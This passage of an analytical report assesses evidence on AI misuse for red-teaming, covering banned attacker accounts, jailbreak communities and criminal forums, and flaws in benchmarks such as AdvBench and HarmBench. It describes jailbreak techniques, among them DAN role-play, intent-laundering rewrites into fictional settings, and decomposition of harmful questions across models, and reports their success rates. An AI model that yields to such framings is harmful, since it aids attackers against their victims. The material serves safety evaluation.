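Suppose a developer has a list of 20 techniques. Four are the common ones above, with their real frequencies. Five are techniques for working inside a victim's systems: logging in remotely, using valid accounts, copying stored passwords, packing up stolen data, and planting web shells (malicious programs that give control of a web server). The other 11 are assorted rare techniques. This example gives each of the last 16 techniques the average frequency of 25 accounts.

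Guru and colleagues found that the five hands-on techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts, so they get a weight of 4 here. The most common tactics were about equally frequent among high-risk and low-risk accounts, so the common techniques get a weight of 1. Rare techniques also get a weight of 1. With these weights, three invented test sets compare as follows.

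| Invented test set | By count | By frequency | By frequency and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 rarities | 11 of 20 = 55% | 275 of 2,434 = 11% | 275 of 2,809 = 10% |
| The 5 hands-on techniques | 5 of 20 = 25% | 125 of 2,434 = 5% | 500 of 2,809 = 18% |
| The 4 common techniques | 4 of 20 = 20% | 2,034 of 2,434 = 84% | 2,034 of 2,809 = 72% |

The sets rank differently under each measure. The developer that tests only the rare techniques can truthfully say it covers most of the list, but its tests miss almost nine-tenths of what attackers used the model for. When risk is included, the hands-on techniques rank above the rare ones, because the most worrying accounts used hands-on techniques disproportionately often.

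The risk-weighted order is the least certain of the three. Fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for remote logins, so a frequency of 25 is too high for at least one of the hands-on techniques. If all five had a frequency of 12, they would again rank behind the rarities. The order also depends on the choice of weight. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored only about 1.2 times the average, and a weight of 1.2 for the hands-on techniques would leave the frequency order unchanged. A weight based on the money victims lose might be much larger than 4. A developer that reports risk-weighted coverage therefore needs to publish its weights, because they reflect its judgement of which harms matter most.

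Common techniques don't necessarily need the most tests. A few dozen prompts may be enough to show how a model responds to requests for disguised malware, while a rare technique with severe consequences may need a long search. Knowing how often attackers use each technique is most useful for finding omissions, such as a test set for computer attacks that contains no malware requests.

A red team also can't reconstruct a realistic attacker from the published frequencies alone. If it combined the 16 most common techniques, it would use as many as the median account did, but perhaps no real account used that combination. To copy an attacker, the team would need to know which techniques occur together and in what order.

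### What ATT&CK cannot yet record

ATT&CK describes what an attacker did but has no entry for how much of it a model decided. Guru and colleagues identify several behaviours it leaves out: a model linking the stages of an attack by itself, changing course in response to what it finds, selecting targets, and acting without human intervention. They consider these behaviours the main difference between the most dangerous attackers and the rest.

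GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group's Claude agents carried out successive stages of an intrusion themselves, which a list of techniques doesn't show. A test set could therefore reach 100% coverage on all three measures even if it tested every technique in a separate conversation. To cover this behaviour, testers would have to give the model tools and a goal, then record how many stages it completes between human instructions.

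Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across ATT&CK's existing tactics, and Anthropic has discussed changes with MITRE. The study used an older edition of ATT&CK. In April 2026 MITRE split Defense Evasion, the largest tactic in the study, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The April edition also added an entry for attackers who query public AI services, according to Hermes Codex, a cybersecurity reference site. The October edition added more techniques involving AI, and Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists direct and indirect prompt injection among them. These entries record particular uses of AI or attacks on it, but not how long an agent worked alone.

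The changes also affect comparisons over time. A developer that measured its coverage in March and again in November could get a different percentage without changing any tests, so it needs to state which edition it used.

### Why the share of risky accounts rose

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as evidence that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

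In the first half, the dataset had about one riskier account for every two low-risk ones, and in the second half about 1.3 for every low-risk one. If the real mix of attackers stayed the same and better detection explained the whole rise, a riskier account would have had to become roughly 2.5 times as likely to enter the dataset, relative to a low-risk one. That is a large change for one year, but not impossible for a company that was building new monitoring for serious attacks and choosing accounts by how much detail it had about them.

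The score could also have risen without any change in the attackers' behaviour. It depends partly on how far the model can enable harm, so the same request would score higher with a more capable Claude. Such a rise would still reflect a real increase in danger.

Many accounts also score close to the line between low and medium risk. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average increase of about 0.6 standard deviations would raise the share above the line from 33% to 56%. A change in the average score would describe the trend better than the share above the line, but the report gives only one average for the whole year.

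The techniques changed much less than the score. The median stayed at 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques were largely the same. Use of Claude to find accounts on a victim's system rose 8.9% and automated data theft rose 6.2%, while capability development fell 12% and phishing fell 8.6%. These changes fit the claim that attackers were moving from preparation to work inside networks, but they are modest and may be affected by the same changes in detection. A red team could reasonably add tests of work inside a network while keeping those for malware, which remained the most common request.

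The study also says that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Its figures are shares of a selected group of accounts, so they can't establish growth in the total.

### Who is missing from the records

An attacker enters this dataset only if Anthropic notices the account, bans it and has enough information to classify its techniques. Someone who made one malicious request and left would probably provide too little information, so the median of 16 techniques is likely too high for attackers in general. Anthropic may never notice a careful attacker whose requests look like ordinary administration.

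Differences in detection can create a pattern that doesn't exist among attackers. Suppose 1,000 accounts ask openly for malware and another 1,000 use an agent to explore networks with commands an honest administrator might also use. If Anthropic caught 50% of the first group and 5% of the second, its records would show 500 malware accounts and 50 network explorers. The ratio in the study is similar, with 560 accounts that worked on malware and 54 that used Claude for lateral movement. These detection rates are invented, and the real gap may well reflect what attackers want. But without an estimate of the real rates, coverage weighted by frequency partly measures how well a test set matches what the developer's own detectors catch.

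This problem can reinforce itself. Anthropic has used the study to expand its detection of techniques associated with high risk scores. If the new detectors work, next year's records will contain more of those techniques even if attackers use them no more often. Tests based on those records would then concentrate further on behaviour that the company already knows how to find. Examining a random sample of accounts that no detector had flagged could limit this, but it would raise privacy concerns because it would mean reading the conversations of mostly innocent people.

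The 832 accounts are also a tiny part of Anthropic's enforcement. The company banned 690,000 accounts for all reasons in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The study's accounts equal less than 0.06% of the 1.45 million. These totals are too broad to show how common computer attacks are, let alone to serve as incident rates. In August 2025 the company mentioned only its usage policy as grounds for a ban, but by January 2026 it also listed its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves.

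Some bans are mistakes. Anthropic reversed about 3% of appealed bans in each half of 2025 and 11% in the first half of 2026. Most banned users never appeal, so the true error rate is unknown, but it is probably lower among the 832 accounts because the researchers chose cases with detailed evidence.

Guru and colleagues also treat each account as one attacker, but the propagandist in Bangladesh used 29 accounts. If an intruder did the same, the study could count their habits many times over. The study covers only computer attacks, so it would exclude the rental fraudsters however many accounts they opened. A similar dataset for fraud would need its own catalogue of methods, since ATT&CK mostly doesn't cover adverts, cover stories and dealings with tenants.

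The dependence on one developer is easier to fix. Anthropic's coding agent may attract people who want to write malware, while someone who wants an unmonitored model can use an open-weight one. MITRE (2024) describes a computer security project that collects organisations' voluntary reports of attackers' techniques, anonymises them and combines them to find the most common techniques. If OpenAI, Google and other developers pooled their records of banned accounts in the same way, testers could see which requests are common across developers and which reflect one company's customers or detectors. The pool would still leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers, because no developer keeps a record of their use.

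## What jailbreak communities and criminal forums show

Hobbyist chat servers, image boards and criminal forums can show misuse whether or not a developer's detectors caught it. Their users include people who run open-weight models on their own computers, people whose accounts a developer has closed, and people who tried a model once and gave up. But these sources cover only what people choose to post, and some post to boast or to sell something.

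### Four groups that share methods

A jailbreak found online may come from any of four groups. Hobbyists want to see whether they can beat the safeguards. A second group wants particular content the model refuses to produce, much of it sexual. Criminals want to make money, and some buy or sell tools for the purpose. Paid researchers look for weaknesses to report.

The first two groups overlap. In the survey behind *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 168 men and 60 women had tried to jailbreak a chatbot. They mainly wanted to explore its limits, entertain themselves or get information it had refused them, none of which implies a wish to harm anyone. Among the men, just under 100 gave each of the first two reasons and 85 gave the third, so many had more than one reason.

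Much of the activity is casual even at events held to attack models. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) includes conversations from public red-team events at DEF CON, a hacker conference. When the researchers read a sample from these events and from a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations, most were general questions or tests of what the system could do. The jailbreak attempts were about as complex as ordinary chat. But the researchers identified attempts by how toxic the user's language was, so a polite request for a fraudulent email would have counted as normal.

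| Group | What counts as success | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | The model breaks its rules | They post the method or look for another puzzle |
| People seeking forbidden content | Content good enough to keep | They reuse the method until it fails |
| Criminals | Money or access | They build the method into a scheme, or drop it if older tools are cheaper |
| Paid researchers | A finding that the developer accepts | They report the method and the developer tries to block it |

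Red teams belong to the fourth group. Of the other three, they most resemble the hobbyists, because both usually end an attempt when the model gives a forbidden answer, and neither has to make money from it. Red teams least resemble the criminals, who mostly use AI for work that needs no jailbreak.

### How often shared jailbreaks work

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) built a system that searched for jailbreaks on Discord (a group chat app), Reddit, the code-sharing site GitHub, Twitter and security forums. It found 198 distinct prompts between January and May 2025. The researchers rewrote each prompt in 71 ways, for example by translating it, padding it with harmless text or adding an emotional appeal. They then tested these versions on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, all since superseded.

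| Where the system found the prompt | Share of prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 31.3% | 2.1% |
| GitHub | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 7.6% | 1.7% |

Discord's lead depends partly on where the researchers looked, since the system searched only the servers, discussion boards and repositories they had picked. They think live conversation on Discord lets users refine an attack quickly. This is plausible, but they did not follow any prompt over time.

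The success rates are low, but the 2.8% figure is an average over all 71 rewritings and nine models, so it doesn't measure how often a prompt from Discord works as posted. Some rewritings may have spoiled a prompt that worked, and the prompt's author may never have had most of the models in mind. Methods also transferred poorly, with only 16.9% of the rewritings succeeding more than 2% of the time on models from more than one family.

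Elsewhere in the paper, Gasmi and colleagues report much higher success rates, 11.3% for prompts they scored as low-risk and 16.9% for moderate ones, without explaining the difference. These rates come from 22,152 tests, which is exactly 71 rewritings of each of the 312 prompts the researchers had before they removed near-duplicates. The whole experiment had nine times as many runs, one for each model, so the higher rates probably count a rewritten prompt as successful if it worked on any of the nine. If a prompt had an independent 2% chance of working on each model, its chance of working on at least one would be 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17%, which is close to the reported figures. It also seems that the duplicates stayed in the tests, although the researchers attribute the extra runs to retries.

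If this reading is right, both sets of figures are useful, because the lower rates apply to someone who must use one particular model and the higher rates to someone who can try nine. Most people who misuse models are free to try several.

### The market for criminal chatbots

The best-known early jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", in which users asked ChatGPT to play a character without rules. Gasmi and colleagues recount that users refined it across several platforms well before researchers analysed it formally. Criminal sellers soon offered chatbots that they advertised as having no safeguards. The most famous were WormGPT and FraudGPT.

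*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier study of 212 malicious AI services. Customers could use them to write deceptive emails, build fake websites and generate attack code. But the researchers identified only eight underlying models, so most of the services differed mainly in name and packaging. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that this work dates from 2023. Models and safeguards have changed considerably since.

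Some sellers admitted they had added little. In 2024, people who claimed to have developed one criminal chatbot said on a forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They had built it on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model, and said that anyone could do as well or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT. They blamed the press for making the product sound dangerous.

The trade in criminal AI products had not improved much by 2025. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examines 163 conversations on 21 criminal forums from January to July 2025. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* gives some of the results. WormGPT accounted for 26% of the mentions of criminal AI products, FraudGPT for 18% and DarkGPT for 16%. Many products were wrappers that add a jailbreak to the customer's request and pass it to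 a mainstream model. Buyers complained of poor quality and services that soon vanished, and worried that sellers were recording what they typed. Some sellers had moved on to custom work, such as running models for clients without suitable computers or automating fraudulent phone calls.

Free alternatives have also undercut the sellers. Lin and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for uncensored ones, which lack safeguards or have had them removed. Testing every model would have taken too long, so they traced how models and training data derived from one another and inferred which models were uncensored. They identified 11,598, and all 84 that they checked at random were uncensored. Twenty-five of the 11,598 had more than a million downloads each.

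Those downloads are a poor measure of misuse. The most popular model, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model released without moderation. Programmers use it as a starting point for all kinds of software. Lin and colleagues found better evidence of criminal interest on three underground forums, which had 32 listings for uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build substitutes for WormGPT.

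The criminal brands are therefore less important to a red team than they sound. A red team that tests a wrapper is testing a mainstream model with someone else's jailbreak. An uncensored model has no refusals to test, so it is more useful to measure how much it can do compared with a more capable protected model.

### What criminals do with AI

Hughes and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on what happens after the sale. They searched for AI terms in CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. The search terms included "model" and "prompt", which have other meanings, so the total overstates how much members discussed AI.

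A statistical program sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. Two researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They chose 600 at random, and a language model picked the rest as relevant to "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain language and a model writes it. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The language model's selection of threads made AI coding look far more prominent than it was, because the model had been instructed to look for it, and missed more common uses that turned up in the random samples. A red team that profiles attackers by having a model search forums could make the same mistake. Dupont and colleagues also found their threads with an AI search tool, though they analysed them by hand.

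Hughes and colleagues found plenty of curiosity about criminal chatbots but no significant evidence that anyone had used one successfully to learn hacking or write working tools. Members asked for free access, speculated about the future and posted chats that covered crime in general terms. When AI helped with code, it mostly saved time for people who could already program, often in their legitimate jobs. Beginners got more from ready-made attack scripts, which were already plentiful. The researchers found no credible accounts of members using a model to find new software vulnerabilities.

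AI had made more difference to schemes that repeatedly earn small amounts of money. Members used it to fill websites with text that earns advertising income, write eBooks, run social media bots and chat with the targets of romance scams. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of the study, reports that AI worked best for hiding the patterns that defenders look for and for running bots used in fraud and in harassing women. Even these uses took a lot of manual work.

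The members' complaints are at least as informative as their successes:

- Jailbreaks for mainstream models became hard to find after late 2024, and those that worked usually lasted a few days or a week.
- Open-weight models that run offline were slower and less capable, and needed expensive hardware.
- AI-written code broke in ways that only a programmer could repair.
- Accounts reached their usage limits too quickly.
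- Relying on AI caused programmers' own skills to decline.
- Google's AI summaries took visitors from the websites that members ran for advertising income, and some lonely people now talked to chatbots instead of romance scammers.

Hughes and colleagues later added data up to 10 July 2026. From January, forum members widely adopted Claude for coding, as the software industry was doing. They still used it mostly for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and newcomers still complained that they could not get useful results. A typical new complaint came from people who had finished a program with AI but could not find anyone to pay for it. Members also used agents, but mainly for dull administrative tasks and running bots.

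*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of fraud, supports the same conclusion. It draws on about 373,000 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network, from February 2018 to January 2026. Only 0.30% mentioned AI, and 62% of those mentions came from the hacking community. WormGPT and similar tools came up 109 times. AI came up three times in the community that discusses banks and five times in the one that discusses money laundering.

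Sundriyal and colleagues' conclusion that AI has saturated the communities where members build knowledge seems too strong, since AI terms appeared in only about 1% of posts and comments even in the hacking community. But word counts cannot measure how much members use AI, because a fraudster who has ChatGPT translate a message has no more reason to mention it on a forum than to mention a spellchecker.

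### Why developers describe a more serious threat

Forum posts suggest that criminals have struggled to gain much from AI. But Anthropic's September 2026 report describes lone operators breaking into many organisations with AI agents, and most of the accounts in its study of banned users had worked on malware. Part of the difference comes from who appears in each source. Anybody can join most of the forums in CrimeBB, and a Russian espionage group has no reason to discuss its work there. Anthropic publishes its most notable cases, which would exclude the many people whose attempts failed.

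Anthropic's records show what people asked for, while forum members describe what they got. Their complaints lend some support to the suspicion that many beginners among the banned users asked for help with more techniques than they could use.

Timing explains only part of the difference between the forum data and Anthropic's intrusion cases. The forum data end only weeks after Fable 5 launched, so they don't cover what criminals have done with the models released since. But several of the intrusions took place in 2025 or early 2026, well within the period that Hughes and colleagues covered. A few capable attackers could have gained a lot while most forum members did not.

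Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that successful criminals may keep quiet, but argue that a method with real benefits would have produced a trade in guides, tools and services, as earlier innovations did. They found no such trade in AI automation for botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or similar businesses. The argument is convincing for methods that earn more when sold widely, but weaker when a group would lose its advantage by selling its method.

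The sources conflict less on fraud and propaganda, because OpenAI also saw attackers adding AI to old methods. Hughes and colleagues found "compelling evidence" that safeguards make it harder for novices to use AI for crime at scale. This conclusion is more persuasive because they are openly sceptical of AI companies.

They are also sceptical of laboratory tests, arguing that what experienced researchers can achieve with a jailbreak and good equipment is a poor guide to what criminals will find practical or profitable. This is a fair objection to using such tests as forecasts, but they can still be used to find weaknesses. To emulate a typical forum member, a red team would mostly need to ask for ordinary code and sales text, then check whether the results made money.

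### Who supplies and who teaches

Communities that make sexual images of real people without their consent have adopted AI much more thoroughly. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed the text of 282,154 comments from a long-running discussion on the image board 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, all from June to November 2025. The researchers did not view the images.

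The two sites had different users. On 4chan, people mostly wanted to make images on their own computers with open-weight models. They exchanged LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a model to a particular purpose, such as producing one person's likeness. Community guides led to 156 LoRAs depicting 141 famous women and no men. On Reddit, the researchers concentrated on commercial "nudification" apps, which alter an uploaded photograph and need no technical skill. They found 54. Many users advertised the apps to earn credits for recruiting paying customers, and two-thirds of those who mentioned an app also posted a referral link.

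On 4chan, 62 of 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image, or 0.4%, received a reply with an image or resource. Learning to make images oneself was more promising. Members whom the researchers call educators answered technical questions, shared files and kept guides available. They wrote 1.3% of the comments, but 40 of the 71 named users who began making images during the study had earlier exchanges with an educator.

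That last figure suggests that teaching matters, but it doesn't show how much. Most 4chan users are anonymous, and the named users wrote only about 4% of the comments. Medeiros and colleagues also don't report how many named users talked to an educator but never made an image. Still, their account is consistent with what Hughes and colleagues found on criminal forums, where newcomers wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. A test that leaves a novice alone with a chatbot omits the people who would answer the novice's questions.

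A test of one company's chatbot also doesn't cover the way these images are usually made. The necessary parts come from model developers, hosting sites and other users, and most of the software runs where no developer can refuse a request. Hosted models still matter. Grok, the model built into the social network X, accounted for 12.9% of the mentions of specific models on 4chan. Hughes and colleagues contrast early 2026, when Grok's image generator let untrained users make such pictures easily, with the period before it, when forum members were selling the images as a service. Those sales suggest that safeguards elsewhere had made the images hard for most people to produce.

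Suppliers can affect the trade, but the effect is hard to measure. When one app reserved the right to cancel referral credits, mentions of it on Reddit fell sharply, and some users moved to other apps. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, removed models that depicted real people. Mentions of tools and files on 4chan rose briefly that July and August, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest that the trade had moved there. Their data begin in June, so they cannot compare the rise with activity before the removal.

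### What people do not post in public

Someone who finds a good jailbreak has reasons to keep it private. If they post it, the developer may see it and block the method, and a criminal also risks helping competitors or attracting the police. They lose nothing by sharing a method that never worked or has stopped working, so public collections may overrepresent weak prompts.

Suppose people discover 1,000 jailbreaks, of which 100 work well. If they post 10% of the good ones and 50% of the others, a researcher will find 10 good jailbreaks among the 460 posted, or about 2%, although the true share is 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example shows only that public prompts can have a low success rate even when private ones have a much higher rate.

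There is some evidence of a divide between what people share publicly and what they share privately. On 4chan, long-standing members wrote 8% of the comments but made a third of the references to Session, an encrypted messaging app. Some said that they kept more extreme images for private groups there, partly because they thought American law would not reach them. Gasmi and colleagues found no public jailbreak that scored as high-risk on their scale, and infer that the most dangerous ones stay private. That is possible, but highly dangerous jailbreaks may also simply be rare.

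Closed forums are harder to study, but some data from them is available. The company that supplied data to Dupont and colleagues collects from invitation-only criminal forums as well as beginners' sites. According to Hughes and colleagues, that study also found much interest in jailbreaking mainstream models and very little successful use of custom criminal ones. This makes it less likely that the disappointing results on open forums are due only to their members' low skill, though people in small private chats may still have better methods.

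Public posts can exaggerate too. Sellers praise their own products, and some accounts use AI-written posts to build a reputation. From January 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams, typically offers of Claude access that the seller did not have. A prompt may not work even if hundreds of people have copied it.

### How quickly shared methods go stale

Red teams borrow from these communities, at least indirectly. OpenAI tests its models against known jailbreaks, and some people who build prompt sets told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that they wanted to study jailbreaks already in use. Red teams mainly borrow the hobbyists' wording, and the criminals' schemes, complaints and choices between tools seldom appear in published tests.

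Gasmi and colleagues say that online communities often find methods weeks or months before formal security assessments do. DAN fits this pattern, but the researchers took a single snapshot and did not compare dates of discovery, so the size of any delay is unknown. The delay may also have shrunk since developers began using automated attackers to try many variations before releasing a model.

Even a few weeks' delay would matter because jailbreaks last so briefly. If each method works for seven days and a red team collects everything posted over the previous 90 days, only about 8% of its collection will still work on the day of the test. A model could resist the other 92% without being any safer against this week's methods. On an open-weight model, by contrast, an old jailbreak keeps working because nobody can update the copies people have already downloaded.

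Old prompts remain useful for comparing a new model with its predecessor. To learn what the communities can do now, a red team could repeatedly give testers with a hobbyist's skills only the material that is public that week. It could then record how long they take to find a working method and how long that method keeps working. Those two times would indicate how much the safeguards inconvenience someone who has to start again whenever a method fails.

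## How test prompts compare with attackers' requests

Researchers write many of the prompts in published tests, or have a model write them, to represent harmful requests in general, rather than taking them from forums or banned accounts. AdvBench and HarmBench are two of the most widely used sets. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, count more than 5,700 papers that cite these sets or their main derivatives. If the prompts differ from attackers' requests in ways that affect a model's answers, many published success rates are a poor guide to how models respond to attackers.

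### Overt wording and repeated requests

Golchin and Wetter looked at the most frequent words and phrases in the two sets and found that expressions such as "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught", which they call triggering cues, were unusually common. Some cues sound bad in any context, while others, such as "step-by-step instructions", do so only as part of a harmful request. They think even unskilled attackers rarely write so openly, because the wording makes a refusal more likely.

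The two researchers also measured repetition by comparing every pair of prompts within each set, using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% had an almost exact copy. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench's requests had no close match, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive. At the same threshold, 16% of its requests had a close match, compared with 3.5% of the mathematics problems.

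Near-duplicate requests make a test look more precise than it is. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-duplicates, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207. If a model responds the same way to every request in a group, the real margin of error is about 1.6 times as wide as the one calculated from 520 requests. Repetition could be realistic if it matched how often attackers ask for each thing, but AdvBench's duplicates share sentence structure as well as aim.

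The prompts are also short. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) gives an average of about 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) for HarmBench's direct requests, and a maximum of 39. That leaves little room for a cover story, let alone the files and instructions that an intruder gives a coding agent. WildJailbreak's harmful prompts are longer, averaging 142 tokens, but language models wrote them by rewriting direct requests with tactics taken from users' own jailbreaks, so they aren't a sample of attackers' prompts either.

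### What happened when the wording changed

To find out whether models react to a request's wording or its aim, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests. It replaced words that have bad associations and moved each request from the real world into an invented setting, with instructions to keep the aim and the details. GPT-5.1 also judged ten models' answers. An answer to a rewritten request counted as a success only if GPT-5.1 rated it both unsafe and practical in the real world.

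| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.93% | 82.61% | 11.00% | 78.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.42% | 79.71% | 8.50% | 70.50% |
| Grok 4 | 17.87% | 90.82% | 36.00% | 80.00% |
| GPT-4o | 0.00% | 81.18% | 0.50% | 89.00% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.48% | 86.96% | 4.00% | 70.50% |
| Mean of all ten models | 3.86% | 87.54% | 10.55% | 79.10% |

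The mean success rate rose from 3.54% to 88.06% on StrongREJECT, a third set that was not used to design the rewriting method. When GPT-5.1 was given its failed versions and allowed to try again, the success rate reached at least 90% for every model on every set within five versions of each request. Golchin and Wetter conclude that these sets mostly measure whether a model detects alarming words, and therefore overstate its safety.

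The rise is far too large to be chance, and a separate study supports the same conclusion. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) used language models to screen requests produced by eight known jailbreak methods. On average, the models let through about 2% of requests from a method that leaves obvious signs of an attack, and 75% from one that produces ordinary-looking questions. The methods also differ in other ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that appearance made the difference.

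Golchin and Wetter's experiment changed the alarming words in each request but also added a fictional setting, which is an old jailbreak tactic. The original prompts had also been public for years, so developers may have trained their models to refuse them or close copies. Two more versions would have helped separate these explanations: one that kept the real-world setting and changed only the words, and one that rephrased each request but kept its harmful purpose just as obvious. The experiment shows that a low success rate on AdvBench doesn't carry over to other forms of the same requests, but not how much of the difference came from changing the alarming words.

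### How attackers write

The claim that the sets are unrealistic has weaker support, because Golchin and Wetter did not compare the sets with a sample of attackers' prompts. They took three properties of attacks from earlier literature: attackers hide their purpose, carefully design requests to get past filters, and write prompts that differ from everyday ones. Much of that literature predates chatbots. It includes a 2002 book about manipulating people and research on fooling image classifiers.

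The first and third properties also conflict. A fraudster's request passes for a letting agent's because it resembles an everyday prompt. Much documented misuse looked this ordinary, including the Russian operators' progress reports and the Iranian units' requests for software.

Golchin and Wetter could have used existing samples for a comparison. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) lists ToxicChat, with 10,166 samples from people's conversations with the chatbot Vicuna, and a collection of 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other places. Probably few of the writers were criminals, but either collection would have shown how often people use overt wording when they want something a model should refuse.

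Some attackers do write openly. Claims Journal (2026) describes transcripts that the security company Gambit supplied from a breach of Mexican government systems. The attacker told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to report flaws, but also told it to delete logs and hide the command history. Claude replied that an honest tester would have no reason to hide. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed plan. The Iranian user building surveillance tools was sometimes just as open.

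Such cases can't show how common attackers who state their aims openly are, but they suggest that an AdvBench prompt can resemble an attacker's first attempt. AdvBench's greater fault is that the test ends when the model refuses, which is when the attacker in Mexico changed approach. The rewritten prompts aren't necessarily more realistic, because attackers in the case reports usually posed as security testers, students or analysts and did not set their requests in imaginary worlds.

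### Whether the answers would help anyone

Because an answer about an invented world might be useless in the real one, Golchin and Wetter had their judge rate practicality too. On average, it rated at least 98% of the unsafe answers practical. They checked the judge against three human experts on 100 answers. It matched the experts' majority view of practicality 94% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 77% of the time.

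The 94% agreement is limited evidence that GPT-5.1 can judge whether an answer is practical, because raters will often agree when nearly every answer gets the same rating. If the experts had called 94 of the 100 answers practical, a judge that always chose "practical" would also have matched them 94% of the time. GPT-5.1 also rated answers to prompts it had written, and the experts rated the answers without trying to use them.

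In one published example, Gemini 3 Pro described a disinformation campaign in an invented setting, from audience research to damage control after exposure. Golchin and Wetter argue that the answer is practical because it matches what actual campaigns do. The match is good evidence that the answer kept its harmful content despite the fictional setting. But it also suggests that a propagandist could learn much the same from published accounts of those campaigns, in which case the model's answer would add little. A fictional setting probably preserves general advice on organising a scheme better than instructions that depend on working code or exact measurements.

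### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking pieces

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that openly harmful test questions don't reflect actual misuse, however they are worded. Their main example is from January 2025, when a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. The soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets (sold for shooting practice), the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not directly asked how to build a bomb.

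A test made of requests for bomb-making instructions would have missed this user. The example is weaker evidence of decomposition, because the soldier may have just asked what he wanted to know, with no plan to avoid a refusal. It also doesn't show much uplift, since a search engine could have answered the question about fireworks. Brown and colleagues' second example is better evidence. People applying for remote jobs under false identities used models for each step of recruitment, such as cover letters and interview answers, and each request looked like an honest applicant's.

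The researchers also find two faults in existing tests. Sets such as HarmBench are too easy to show uplift. With a simple jailbreak, most of the models they tried, including weak ones that anyone can download, scored over 80% on HarmBench's questions about chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime. The second fault is that models rarely refuse questions in tests of dangerous knowledge. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a leading set, so it can't show whether safeguards work.

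Brown and colleagues therefore built a set of questions that are both hard and refused:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions from WMDP to make them more harmful, producing 4,800 candidates.
2. The researchers kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed about the answer.
3. Of those, they kept the 1,227 that safety-trained Claude models refused.
4. They then discarded any question that weak open-weight models could usually answer, which left 50 on biology. The same process gave them 15 on cybersecurity.

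In the decomposition attack, a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, splits a question into parts, puts each part to a stronger model separately and combines the replies. Brown and colleagues define uplift on a set of tasks *T* as

Δ(*T*) = *r*<sub>attack</sub>(*T*) − *r*<sub>weak</sub>(*T*),

where *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the share of tasks completed with the stronger model's help and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the share that the weak model completes alone. The table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly. Each attack could call the stronger model at most 12 times per question.

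| Stronger model | Direct question | Best of four jailbreak methods | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Decomposition clearly outperformed the best jailbreak on GPT-5 and o3, but on the other five models the best jailbreak did about as well or better. Decomposition worked even though the stronger model, GPT-5, answered only 48.3% of the parts.

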